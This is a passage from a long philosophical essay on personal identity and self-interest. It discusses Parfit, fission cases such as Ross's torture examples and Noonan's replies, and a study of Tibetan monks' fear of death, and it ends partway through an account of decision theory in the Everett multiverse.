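Labukt compares accepting his conclusion to learning that one will die in about a year. That conclusion would be bad news for most people, but a relief for anyone who dreads old age. He doesn't expect people to stop saving, because we are each well placed to help the person who will later have our body, and we would still find it easier to care about that person than about others.

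The argument's weakness is that it also works in reverse. If no small difference in the size of the pieces or the speed of replacement matters, then replication and metabolism must have the same effect, but we still don't know what that effect is. Someone who is sure she has a self-interested reason to avoid agony next year can start from metabolism and conclude that a replica would deserve her concern too, which is Parfit's view of the teletransporter.

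Labukt answers that we are bad judges of slow, imperceptible changes and tend to assume that the way our bodies work can't be bad for us. He imagines humanoids whose bodies never replace their matter. They discover a treatment that would make their bodies replace it as ours do and slightly improve their health in old age. Their philosophers would probably worry about the treatment much more than we worry about metabolism. That may be true, but the woman's certainty about next year's agony wasn't a judgement about molecules, and many people will trust it more than their reactions to replicas on Mars. Labukt claims only that we shouldn't be confident that his conclusion is false.

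### The extreme claim and the moderate claim

Even if Labukt is right, the woman with the bad tooth has nearly as much reason as ever to care about tomorrow. She would lose that reason too under what Parfit calls the *extreme claim*, which is that if reductionism is true and there is no further fact of identity, nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future.

Most philosophers who make this claim are attacking reductionism. Parfit cites Butler's objection that a Lockean would have no reason to care about tomorrow. Richard Swinburne argues that if identity is only physical and psychological continuity, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die, because "in itself surely such continuity has no value". But reductionists can accept the claim too. John Perry, for example, thinks the mere fact that a future pain will be mine gives me no more reason to prevent it than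 I would have if it were a stranger's. He thinks I have a further reason only if the pain would interfere with my projects.

Parfit originally replied that Butler and Swinburne had made an unfair comparison. Suppose he is about to die, and a replica will finish his book and care for his children. If he believes in a further fact and thinks the replica lacks it, this will seem a small consolation compared with staying alive. He compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon in daytime. Once we decide that there is no further fact, the sun has set, and the moon may be the brightest thing in the sky. He added that even people who believe in a further fact must give the continuities some importance, since nobody could plan or think without memory and intention.

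Parfit later decided that this reply was too weak. Swinburne can agree that memory and intention matter a great deal when they come with the further fact, and still deny that they give us any reason for concern without it. Comparing self-concern to our concern for people we love, who are not identical to us, doesn't answer him. Someone who doubts that I have reason to care about my own future can also ask why I should care now about what will happen to my daughter next year. Concern for her also differs from ordinary self-concern, because I can dread her future pain without expecting to feel it.

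The alternative is the *moderate claim*, that psychological connectedness and continuity do give us reason for special concern. Parfit concluded that both claims were defensible and knew of no argument that refuted either. The fact that everyone cares about their own future doesn't settle the matter, because evolution would have given us this concern whether or not it was justified. Animals without it would have been less likely to survive and reproduce.

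Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that we can resist the extreme claim. He thinks we plan and look ahead because of relations to our future selves that are more important than identity. One strategy he considers is to deny that a further fact would justify concern any better than the continuities do. This seems a fair challenge to Swinburne. If it is puzzling why I should care about someone because she will have my memories, it is at least as puzzling why I should care because of a fact that makes no difference to her memories, character or body.

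The extreme claim doesn't imply that the woman should refuse the treatment. The 30 units of pain will still be bad for whoever feels them, and she has as much reason to prevent them as to prevent a stranger's pain. If she gives a stranger's pain at least a third of the weight of her own present pain, she should go to the dentist. Whether she should then care equally about everyone is a separate question. Classical decision theory would also allow her to act on any special concern she feels for tomorrow's patient, even if nothing justifies it.

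### Caring about oneself as a friend

Other philosophers try to show that prudence can be reasonable even if identity doesn't support it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Jennifer Whiting's collected essays, *First, Second, and Other Selves*, she thinks that caring about a future self helps to create the continuity that makes that self one's own. This reverses the usual explanation, that people care specially about their future selves because they will be those selves. Whiting's model is friendship, where our special concern for our friends is part of what makes them our friends.

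If the woman with the bad tooth cares about tomorrow's patient as she would about a friend, she will have the treatment today, accepting some discomfort to spare the patient something worse. It is less clear what Whiting can say to a woman who doesn't care. *Prudence and Perdurance*, a paper on whether prudence requires identity, discusses Jeremy, who at thirteen is indifferent to what happens to him at eighty-nine. If two stages belong to one person only when they care about each other, the boy and the old man are different people, so the boy can't be neglecting his future self. This excuses Jeremy too easily for the theory to be a good defence of prudence.

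Whiting also bases the best kind of friendship on the friend's good character. The reviewer objects that we would then have no reason to keep a friend rather than "trade up" to a more virtuous stranger. Whiting answers that we are better placed to help the people we already know. The reviewer doubts that this explains how much we care about them, and suggests that a shared history justifies special concern by itself. The reviewer's proposal seems better for a person's future self, because a toothache tomorrow will hurt just as much even if the person's character has become slightly worse overnight.

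### Caring as a means to what one wants

*Prudence and Perdurance* defends self-concern on the assumption that a person consists of distinct, short-lived stages. Under its axiom of prudence, any stage that can deliberate and act has some reason to promote the well-being of every later stage of the same person. Critics have argued that only identity could provide such a reason, but the paper argues that the stage's own desires do.

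A pianist whose only basic desire is to perform at a gala in three years must also want to survive and eat in order to get there. Only her next stage can do the eating, so she has reason to keep that stage in reasonable condition. The paper argues that nothing could deliberate or act without desires of this kind, so every agent has some reason to look after its next stage.

This doesn't yet give the pianist a reason to care about herself in old age. The paper's argument for one relies on anticipation. Someone about to sit down anticipates sitting. If we tell her that she will spill hot coffee on her leg as she sits, she will anticipate the burn too. Suppose that every stage, if fully informed, would anticipate everything the next stage will experience, including that stage's dread of what comes later. A distant pain then gives each earlier stage a reason to prevent it. The coffee example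 shows how people like us react, but the axiom covers every possible agent, and it is much harder to believe that all of them would react this way.

Another argument relies on the rule that people should want now what they expect to want later, unless they expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence by then. The paper's case for the rule is that people who break it can be exploited, though Hedden would deny that this makes them irrational. Few people would accept what the rule implies for Parfit's young Russian, who also breaks it. He expects to want his land back in middle age and has no reason to think he will be irrational or have lost evidence by then, so under the rule he should want it back already.

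If the woman with the bad tooth dreads tomorrow's pain, as nearly everyone would, she wants to avoid it and has good reason to have the treatment. If she felt no dread, she might still have some reason, perhaps because a toothache would stop her working, but that reason might not outweigh 10 units of pain today. *Prudence and Perdurance* accepts this limit. It claims that people psychologically like us have reason to promote the overall well-being of their later stages, but not that every possible agent does. It therefore defends the present-aim theory more than the self-interest theory.

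### Anticipating someone else's pain

Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, tries to explain why dread of this kind is appropriate. I can wince in anticipation of my own flu jab tomorrow, but not of my daughter's, however much I sympathise. Weber nevertheless holds that people can anticipate experiences that won't be their own. A man who is convinced that he is Joe Biden, and hears on the news that Biden will have a jab, can anticipate Biden's jab. Someone who expects to undergo fission can likewise anticipate a jab that only one of her two successors will have, although she will be identical to neither of them.

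On Weber's account, a person anticipates an experience if she imagines having it from the inside, believes it lies in the future, and assumes it is *phenomenally continuous* with her present experience. Experiences are phenomenally continuous when each runs into the next, as the moments of a long flute note do for a listener. Sleep interrupts the stream of experience, but Weber counts this morning's experiences as continuous with last night's because the same brain would have produced a single stream if it had stayed awake.

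He then argues that phenomenal continuity justifies self-concern. Suppose surgeons will wipe out your memories, beliefs and character tonight without interrupting your stream of consciousness, and someone will torture the resulting person tomorrow. Most of us would dread this and accept some pain now to prevent it, even though psychological continuity would be lost. If an injection will instead leave you with all your beliefs and habits but no conscious experience, you have nothing to dread. But anticipation is only a guide, since a woman blind from birth who will see tomorrow has reason to care about that experience even though she can't imagine what it will be like.

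Weber therefore tells the woman to have the treatment, and his reason doesn't depend on what she wants. He thinks that if tomorrow's pain will belong to her stream of consciousness, she ought to care about it even if she feels no dread today, because it will be as urgent then as her present experiences are now. But a stranger's toothache will also be urgent for the stranger, so a defender of the extreme claim can ask why she should care specially about urgency in her own stream. Weber takes the moderate claim for granted, so he doesn't try to answer this.

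Weber's account suggests an answer to Labukt. Weber thinks you have no reason for self-concern about a duplicate on Mars, and he assumes that phenomenal continuity requires the underlying brain structure to continue. That structure doesn't continue if surgeons dissolve your brain and build a copy, but if a machine replaces the molecules one at a time, your brain may be able to produce experience throughout. How large a piece you can safely replace then depends on how much a brain can lose for a moment without losing that ability, so the limit isn't arbitrary, though it may be vague. Anyone who gives this answer has to agree with Unger that replacing every molecule in a tenth of a second could be harmless.

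### Monks and nuns who deny the self

All three defences assume that people will keep caring about their futures, but the Buddhist tradition suggests this concern should weaken once someone stops believing in a lasting self. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this with Tibetan monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online.

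They first asked 520 people, including 60 of the monks and nuns, to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would still be the same in a week, a year and five years. These people also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. Next, 1,585 people, including 300 monks and nuns, answered questions about why the prospect of dying in a year frightened them. Four of these questions concerned the destruction of the self.

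In the last test, each of 1,181 people, including 240 monks and nuns, imagined that they and a stranger would both die of the same disease in six months. They chose who would get a single dose of medicine. It would give the participant six more months, or give the stranger extra time that varied across ten questions, from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
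|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not tested |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not tested |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

The monks and nuns rejected a lasting self more firmly than any other group, and every one of them gave a connectedness rating of zero for five years ahead. Of those asked, 95% said that the absence of a lasting self reassured them about death. But they feared the destruction of the self far more than any other group did. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23 on the same scale. The paper's abstract calls this result a greater fear of death, which is too broad, because the monks and nuns scored about the same as most other groups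 on all the questions combined.

The monks' and nuns' answers about the medicine are even harder to reconcile with their beliefs. Someone who keeps six extra months of life for herself when a stranger could have more than five years, and who considers only the length of time, gives her own life over ten times the weight of the stranger's. Yet the monks and nuns said they would have very little connection to the person who would live those months.

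Nichols and colleagues think the monks and nuns reject the self as a doctrine but still feel like the same person when they remember the past or imagine the future. Buddhist philosophers distinguish beliefs about the self that argument can remove from an innate attachment to it that only long meditation can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators. The doctrine may even make death more frightening if it removes the idea of a soul that survives death but leaves the feeling of being one person during life. The monks and nuns believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a weaker belief in one can't explain the result.

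Other explanations are possible. The monks and nuns may have answered more honestly, or thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's. The study also compared existing groups rather than changing anyone's beliefs, so some other feature of monastic life could be responsible. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* uses the findings to question whether Parfit's view of the self would console people facing death.

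None of this shows whether the monks and nuns had good reason to keep the medicine. If the extreme claim is true, their special concern for themselves was unjustified, however strongly they felt it. But if reasons come from what a person wants, as *Prudence and Perdurance* supposes, a nun who denies that she has a self but still dreads tomorrow's toothache has as much reason as anyone to see the dentist today.

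## Choosing between one tortured successor and two: where self-interest gives no clear answer

The woman with the bad tooth can be sure that only one person will wake up tomorrow with her memories. If two people were going to, she could know exactly how much pain each would feel and still not know how much of it to dread as her own. Nobody has ever divided in this way, and perhaps nobody could, but philosophers have argued about the case since David Wiggins described it in 1967.

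### Dividing a brain

Parfit's argument from fission begins with operations that a person would seem to survive. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull, and the patient wakes up with Brown's memories and character. Noonan (2023) says in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* that most modern philosophers find it undeniable that this patient is Brown. People have also survived strokes that disabled half of the brain, so Brown would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. Parfit assumes that either half could perform the functions of the whole brain, which may be true of only a few people, if any.

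Now suppose the surgeons transplant each half into a different body. Philosophers usually call the two patients Lefty and Righty. Brown can't be both of them, and nothing about the operation makes him one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that Brown is neither, and so no longer exists.

Parfit denies that dividing in this way is nearly as bad as dying. Suppose a nurse offers to destroy the right half of Brown's brain before anyone can transplant it. There would then be no rival candidate, so Brown would survive as Lefty. But Lefty would have the same half of the brain, and the same memories and plans, as if both halves had been transplanted. Brown's relation to Lefty would therefore be the same, and it would be irrational for him to think he had gained anything by accepting. Yet he ought to be desperate to accept if he cared above all about continuing to exist.

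Parfit also gives the argument as a formula:

$$PI = R + U$$

PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R links a person to only one future person. The nurse can make U true only by getting rid of Righty. Since this would not change Brown's relation to Lefty, Parfit thinks U can add only a little to the value of R. Division might be slightly worse than ordinary survival, because Lefty and Righty would both want to write the same book and live with the same woman. But it might be better if Brown had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher.

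Parfit's conclusion has awkward consequences for punishment. We ordinarily think that only the person who committed a crime deserves to be punished for it. Noonan points out that in a society where people could divide at will, a criminal could escape punishment by leaving two successors, neither of whom had committed the crime. If Parfit is right, this principle is only a rule of thumb that works because nobody divides.

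Some philosophers accept that identity isn't what matters in survival but deny that fission preserves what does matter. Heidi Savage takes this view in *What Matters in Survival* (2018) and collects reasons that others have given. Martin finds it almost impossible to imagine oneself in two futures at once. Wolf asks how several successors could sensibly divide one person's property and obligations. These are real difficulties, but having two successors who dispute his property still seems much better for Brown than dying.

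This position is also hard to accept when the future is bad. Gustafsson explains in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that the relation that matters in survival is the one that gives a person special reason to care how a future life goes, even if it will be miserable. If fission breaks that relation, someone facing torture could escape it by dividing, even though two people with all his memories would then be tortured.

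### Two people in one body

Parfit assumes that Brown was one person before the operation. David Lewis proposed in 1976 that there were two people all along, and he defends this view in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis 1983). On this view, Lefty and Righty share a body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they part, and nobody ceases to exist when they separate.

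The view follows from Lewis's definition of a person, which *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* sets out. A person is a collection of person-stages that are all linked to one another by whatever relation matters in survival, and to which no further stage could be added without breaking that condition. The stages before the operation are linked to both Lefty's and Righty's later stages, but Lefty's later stages are not linked to Righty's, so there are two such collections with the same beginning. Lewis adds that we may still say there is "one" person in the bed beforehand, because we can count people who have been identical up to now as one.

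Lewis wanted to show that psychological continuity and identity can both be what matters. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objected that one can still hold without the other. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for another forty years. Before the operation, Lefty was psychologically continuous with the man who would be alive forty years later. If continuity is what matters, Lefty had what matters in survival. But that man is Righty, so if identity is what matters, Lefty didn't have what matters.

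Lewis answers that Lefty could not have wished for his own survival alone. The two men shared one brain when the wish was made, so any selfish wish on Lefty's behalf had to be a selfish wish on Righty's too. They could have only plural wishes, such as "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis thinks the first, weaker wish is the important one, and it comes true for both men because Righty survives.

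Lewis borrows a kind of insurance from a novel to show that ordinary people have the weaker wish too. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On Lewis's view, each recording begins a fission, and the person who dies in the accident is not the one who wakes up. Anyone who would be fairly content with this insurance mainly wants at least one of the people sharing her present stage to survive.

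Whether your wish to survive comes true can then depend on what happens to somebody else. Roache (2010), in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival*, reports Theodore Sider's objection that this takes Lewis a long way from common sense, and adds a different one. If the surgeons had never divided Brown, there would have been only one person in the bed. Lefty and Righty are two people only because of the operation, so neither of them can die before it. If God had guaranteed your survival until Thursday, you would be relieved to hear that Friday's game of Russian roulette had been moved to Wednesday, but people without that guarantee would not be. It is therefore doubtful that we can learn how to feel about fission from people who are certain to survive until the operation.

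A follower of Lewis can reply with his theory of *counterparts*. On this theory, your counterpart is a sufficiently similar individual in another possible world, and what would have happened to you is what does happen to your counterpart. If the surgeons had not divided Brown, a single man would have been the counterpart of both Lefty and Righty, so both would have existed anyway. Roache thinks this reply works for defenders of the view, but only if they accept a controversial theory.

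### Ten years, or ten and nine

Ross (2014), in *Divided we fall*, uses a series of torture cases to argue that the trouble doesn't end with Lewis or Parfit. As Noonan describes them, Clive has been tortured all his life and has to choose between two operations. In Single Torture, surgeons keep the left half of his brain and replace the right half with a new one, and the patient suffers ten more years of torture. In Double Torture, they divide him into Lefty, who suffers ten more years of torture, and Righty, who suffers nine.

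It seems obvious that Clive has no important reason to prefer Double Torture, which only adds a second victim. The choice should be just as easy if some of the details depend on a coin toss. In Stochastic Single Torture, the toss determines which half of the brain the surgeons keep, and the patient suffers for ten years either way. In Stochastic Double Torture, Lefty and Righty each get one original half and one new half. If the coin lands heads, Lefty suffers for ten years and Righty for nine. If it lands tails, Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten.

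Clive's preference will depend on how he takes account of his successors:

| How Clive counts the torture | One successor | Two successors | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the years his successors suffer | 10 | 19 | one successor |
| Averages the years over his successors | 10 | 9.5 | two successors |
| Counts only his own years, and treats fission as his end | 10 | 0 | two successors |

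The figures are the same with or without the coin. Only adding up the years gives the answer most people would accept. Averaging looks even worse with more successors. It would make Clive keener still to have a hundred and one, with one suffering for ten years and a hundred for nine, because the average would then be only about 9.01 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen reject averaging because of what it implies about good lives. They argue that if both patients would live well, it is better for the original person if both transplants succeed than if only one does, even though the average is no higher.

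### Why no account of identity seems to help

If Clive is purely self-interested, he can't simply choose which row of the table to use. He has to work out what will happen to *him*, which requires an account of identity. On the account that requires there to be no rival candidate, he ceases to exist when he divides. That account implies that he should choose Double Torture to escape being tortured, but few people can believe that he would escape it that way.

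The shared-body view does better with Double Torture. If Clive chooses it, there were two people in the bed all along, and both will survive and suffer. Lefty will suffer for ten years, as the single patient would have, and Righty's life is also worse than no life.

Ross introduced the coin as an objection to this view. Anyone in the bed before Stochastic Double Torture is either Lefty or Righty. Each has a 50% chance of ten years of torture and a 50% chance of nine, so the expected duration for each is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 years. In Stochastic Single Torture, the patient is certain to suffer for ten years. A self-interested Clive therefore seems to have an important reason to choose fission after all, although the only effect of choosing it would be that a second person suffers.

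To show that other accounts of identity do no better, Ross lists five claims about these operations, which in Noonan's version come to this:

1. Anyone who chooses to have one half of the brain replaced survives.
2. Whoever wakes up after such a replacement was already there at the time of the choice.
3. If the choice is fission, whoever wakes up with the original left half would also have been there if the choice had been to keep only the left half.
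4. If the choice is fission, whoever wakes up with the original left half would *not* have been there if the choice had been to keep only the right half.
5. If the choice is to keep only the left half, whoever makes it would also have been there if the choice had been to keep only the right half.

All five claims are hard to believe together. According to the third, Lefty would have been there if the surgeons had kept only the left half. According to the fifth, whoever chose that operation would also have been there if the surgeons had kept only the right half. So it seems Lefty would have been there either way, which the fourth claim denies. Ross argues that a self-interested person who rejects any of the five must accept a verdict that few of us could accept.

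Someone who rejects the fourth claim, for example, must deal with a case where the surgeons could have kept only the right half, leaving one patient with ten years of torture. Instead they divide Clive, and Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten. If Lefty would have been that single patient, he has a selfish reason after the operation to be glad of the fission, since it saved him a year. Ross objects that the fission only added nine years of torture, which surely nobody should count in its favour.

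### Nobody to say "I"

Noonan defends the shared-body view against both arguments. He denies that anyone in the bed expects 9.5 years of torture. If Clive chooses Stochastic Double Torture, two men are sharing a brain, and "Clive" doesn't name just one of them. As Lewis pointed out, neither can have a thought about himself that isn't equally about the other. They know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. They don't know whether the man with the left half of the brain will suffer longer, but neither can wonder whether he himself will be that man.

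If Clive chooses one successor, there is only one man in the bed, and he can refer to himself as "I". But he can't know this until he has made the choice, because everything would seem the same to him if there were two. Noonan compares him to someone who talks about a woman's surviving sons without knowing whether she has one or several. After fission, each man can again think about himself. Righty can then truly say that he would have suffered more in Single Torture, but this comes too late to be a reason for choosing fission.

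Noonan rejects the fourth of the five claims and accepts the result. Lefty would have suffered for ten years and now faces nine, so if he is self-interested, he has good reason to prefer what happened, even though God might see nothing good in an extra nine years of torture. This seems right. Someone can be glad for his own sake about an event that made the world worse, such as a rival's death that got him his job.

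But if Lefty has reason to be glad afterwards, anyone looking after his interests beforehand has reason to choose fission for him. Suppose that before the coin versions, a court appoints one guardian for the man who would wake up with the left half of the brain and another for the man who would wake up with the right. On Noonan's view, both men would exist whichever operation took place, so each guardian can easily say whom he represents. Each votes for fission, because it gives his man an expected 9.5 years of torture instead of ten.

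Noonan could reply that a selfish reason has to be one that the person himself can think of in the first person. But self-interest theory is about what makes a person's life go best, and people have interests even when they can't think about themselves, as babies do. The two men can also think in the plural. If they divide without the coin, one of them will suffer for a year less than he otherwise would, and the other will suffer no more than he otherwise would. Noonan says that before the operation they can't truly think that Single Torture would have been worse, but by his own account of what Righty can say later, it would have been worse for one of them.

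So Noonan shows that nobody in the bed can conclude in favour of fission by asking what he himself should expect, but not that fission is against the interests of the people there. Ross's verdict also remains hard to believe. If the two men must decide as "we", they need some way to weigh one man's suffering against the other's, which a purely self-interested person was not supposed to need.

The shared-body view also raises a moral problem. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, six people are about to share a cherry pie, and each would get 32 units of pleasure from an equal slice. One of them announces that next week he will divide into a hundred people. If those hundred already share his body, giving him the whole pie raises the pleasure of each from 32 to 63 units. Together they gain 100 × 31 = 3,100 units, while the other five people lose 5 × 32 = 160. An impartial theorist who counts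 people and adds up their pleasure must give him the whole pie, even if he will have forgotten it by the time he divides. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* calls this result unfair and absurd. The result counts against Noonan's claim that only the metaphysics of the view is in doubt.

### Caring about successors instead

Parfit would advise Clive to stop asking which patient will be him and to care about everyone who will be psychologically continuous with him. Ross thinks this fails too. He says that Parfit's view "cannot avoid counterintuitive implications in certain fission and fusion cases", a sentence that Noonan quotes and doesn't dispute. In fusion, the reverse of fission, two people become one.

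Even without fusion, a Clive who cares about all his successors faces the difficulty of deciding how to combine their lives. Adding up the years of suffering gave the right answer in Ross's cases. But suppose he must choose between ten years of torture for one successor and dividing into a hundred people who would each suffer for two months. The hundred would suffer for nearly seventeen years in total, so if he adds up the years, he should choose the ten years of torture. Many people in his place would surely choose the hundred short ordeals, because nobody would have to endure more than two months. Averaging gives that answer, but it also recommends Double Torture.

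Gustafsson raises a separate objection to the view that psychological continuity is what matters. Some sleeping pills leave people awake for an hour, and by morning they have forgotten the second half of that hour. Suppose you took one nearly an hour ago. If only memories count towards continuity, and the chain of connections must always run forward in time, nobody tomorrow will be psychologically continuous with you as you are now. You would then have no more reason for special concern about tomorrow than if you learned that the pill was a deadly poison.

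We could avoid this by letting the chain run back to the time before the memory loss and then forward to tomorrow morning. But such a chain also runs from Lefty back to Brown and forward to Righty. Lefty should then feel the same special concern for Righty, now a separate man with his own body, as he feels for himself. Gustafsson concludes that purely psychological continuity can't be what matters, and that the connections must run through a continuing brain. This deals with the sleeping pill case, but it doesn't help Clive, because Lefty and Righty each have half of his brain.

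### What Clive may prefer

None of this prevents Clive from using the expected utility formula. He only has to put a value on each outcome. If he counts each year of torture suffered by any successor as −1, the value of Stochastic Double Torture is

$$0.5 \times (-19) + 0.5 \times (-19) = -19$$

and Stochastic Single Torture is worth −10, so he should choose to have one successor. If he averages, he compares −9.5 with −10 and chooses two. If he cares only about his own pain and believes that fission will end him, he compares 0 with −10 and also chooses two. His preferences are coherent in every case, and they meet all of Leonard Savage's conditions.

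The coin doesn't matter to any of these three Clives, because one successor suffers for ten years and one for nine whichever way it lands. The averaging Clive gets his 9.5 by dividing 19 by two, so he needn't be uncertain about anything, including who he will be. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* applies the same point to fission in a multiverse, arguing that an agent who knows she will divide can use decision theory without being uncertain.

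Clive could also use the formula with a concern for fairness. Price suggests that someone with many successors might set a minimum level of well-being and refuse to let any of them fall below it just to give others a modest benefit. That wouldn't settle Clive's choice, because somebody suffers for ten years whatever he does. But he could also count long ordeals as disproportionately bad, an adjustment to the utilities of the kind Wallace allows. If the badness of an ordeal is the square of its length in years, the total is 100 with one successor and 181 with two, so he avoids Double Torture. On the same scale, a hundred ordeals of two months come to less than 3, so he also prefers them to the ten years. He could not have both preferences if he simply added or averaged.

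A present-aim theorist can accept those preferences if they are what Clive cares about on reflection. An impartial theorist who wants as little torture as possible will tell him to have one successor in Ross's cases, whoever that successor is. A self-interest theorist can't advise him until she knows which of the later lives will be his. If she says neither will be, she must recommend fission as an escape. If she says there are two people in the bed, she has to explain how a choice they both make can serve the self-interest of each.

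She could limit her theory to people who will have only one successor. No one has yet had more than one, so her advice about pensions and dentists would stay the same. But she would then need to explain why a person's own good should decide everything when there is one successor and give no guidance when there are two, even though the person's relation to each of the two is the same as it would have been to a single successor.

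## A quantum measurement in a branching world: what to do when every outcome happens to a successor

On an interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, people constantly divide into several successors without noticing. A theory of self-interest that advises only people with a single successor may therefore apply to nobody.

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a state, which can combine several alternatives at once. One property of particles is spin, which is something like rotation. A measurement of spin along a chosen direction always gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the state might be

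$$\sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{up}\rangle + \sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared size of the number in front of it, so up has a probability of 0.1 and down has one of 0.9. In textbook accounts, the measurement makes the state collapse to just one of the alternatives. Everett removed the collapse. As Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, an observer is one more physical system, so if Alice reads the result, she and the particle end up in the combined state

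$$\sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{up; Alice sees up}\rangle + \sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{down; Alice sees down}\rangle$$

Each part of this state develops like an ordinary world. Interactions with the surroundings quickly stop the two parts from affecting each other, a process known as decoherence. The parts are called branches, and 0.1 and 0.9 are their weights. Branching also happens outside laboratories, for example when a cosmic ray may or may not damage a cell.

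In the expected utility formula, the probabilities measure the agent's uncertainty about which state of the world is actual. Alice knows the particle's state and accepts Everett's view, so she is certain that one branch will contain the result up and another the result down. She still needs weights for the values of the outcomes, but she can't get them from ignorance of the facts. The weights might instead reflect her uncertainty about which successor she will become, or a reason to care more about one successor than the other. Either answer brings her relation to later people back into expected utility theory, which, on Price's account, had no need of future selves.

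### Which successor will she become?

Saunders argues in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* that Alice should be unsure what she will see, because she should expect to be one successor or the other without knowing which. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. She shouldn't expect nothing, as if the measurement would kill her, because having two successors is not like dying. Nor should she expect to be both at once, because they will see different results and won't share a mind, so there is no such experience to look forward to. Afterwards, each successor will agree that she became one or the other.

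Saunders compares her to a man who is about to divide into two exactly similar people, in a society where the first to wake inherits everything. Saunders thinks the man should regard keeping his property and losing it as equally likely. Each successor will remember having wondered which would happen, and will feel that he has now found out.

Greaves replies in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that Alice has nothing to be unsure about. On the reductionist view that she and Saunders share, Alice will see a result if some later person-stage sees it and is related to her as people normally are to their later selves. One such stage will see up and another will see down, so Alice knows that she will see each result, though never both together. If she still asks which result she will see, she is assuming that she has only one successor, and she should withdraw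 the question rather than feel uncertain about the answer. Greaves compares this to asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact location.

After the measurement, but before looking at the dial, each of Alice's successors can be uncertain whether she is in the up branch or the down branch. The man's two heirs are in the same position when they wake. They do learn which of the two people they are, but nobody could have asked that before there were two. One could define uncertainty more loosely, so that Alice counts as uncertain if she takes both results into account when she decides. But Saunders needs her uncertainty to explain why she may use decision theory, so he can't define it by the way she makes decisions.

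A remark in Tappenden's *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) seems to favour Greaves, although Tappenden thinks that uncertainty before a measurement makes sense. If someone told Alice everything about the future, she would learn only that her apparatus will read "up" in one branch and "down" in another, with the weights she already knew. Learning the future could remove all of someone's uncertainty about an ordinary coin toss, but Alice would keep hers, which suggests that it was never about a fact she didn't know.

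Saunders and Wallace later tried to restore ordinary uncertainty with a view like Lewis's, on which several people share Alice's body before the measurement and each has only one future. This view has the problem Noonan accepted in Clive's case, that none of these people can think about herself without thinking equally about the others. Wallace now says there may be no fact about whether worlds split or overlap at first and then part. If so, it would be unwise to make Alice's reasons for choosing depend on the answer.

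### Caring by weight

If Parfit is right that division preserves what matters in survival, Alice has reason to care about each of her successors. Greaves thinks this is enough to let Alice use decision theory. Other people consider many possible successors because they don't know which will be real, whereas Alice considers many because all of them will be real. She still has to decide how much weight to give each one, and Greaves calls these weights Alice's caring measure.

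In Greaves's example, someone must decide before a spin measurement whether to sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1, the olives −1 and going without 0. If Alice cares about her successors in proportion to their weights, the value of signing is

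$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$$

and she should sign. She should keep signing until the olives are more than nine times as bad as the chocolate is good. This is the same calculation that she would make if she had one future and a 90% chance of chocolate. An observer who knew only her choices couldn't tell which she believed. If she cared equally about her two successors, signing would be worth 0 and she would be indifferent.

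It is harder to say why she should care nine times as much about one successor as about the other. Both will have her memories, her character and a brain continuous with hers, so neither is more closely connected to her. Greaves accepts that weight must matter in addition to the psychological relations that Lewis and Parfit describe. She suggests we might say there is "more of" the high-weight successor, though both are equally real. Tappenden likewise compares a branch to a road that divides into two narrower roads whose widths add up to its own. These pictures are helpful, but a low-weight successor can be just as unhappy as a high-weight one.

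### What Deutsch and Wallace set out to prove

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that Alice has no choice about her caring measure, and Wallace developed the argument into a formal proof. They aim to show that if an agent knows the weights and meets certain conditions of rationality, she must prefer whichever act has the highest expected utility, where her own tastes set the utilities and the Born weights serve as the probabilities. This is a much stronger result than Savage's. Wallace notes that someone can be 99% sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads without violating any of the usual principles of decision theory.

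The proof begins with equal weights. Suppose the up and down branches each have a weight of 0.5, and Alice can bet on either one for the same prize. Whichever she chooses, she could afterwards destroy every record of the spin but keep any prize. Both bets would then lead to the same physical state, with the prize in one branch of weight 0.5 and no prize in the other. If she cares only about the resulting physical state and doesn't mind losing the records, she must be indifferent between the bets.

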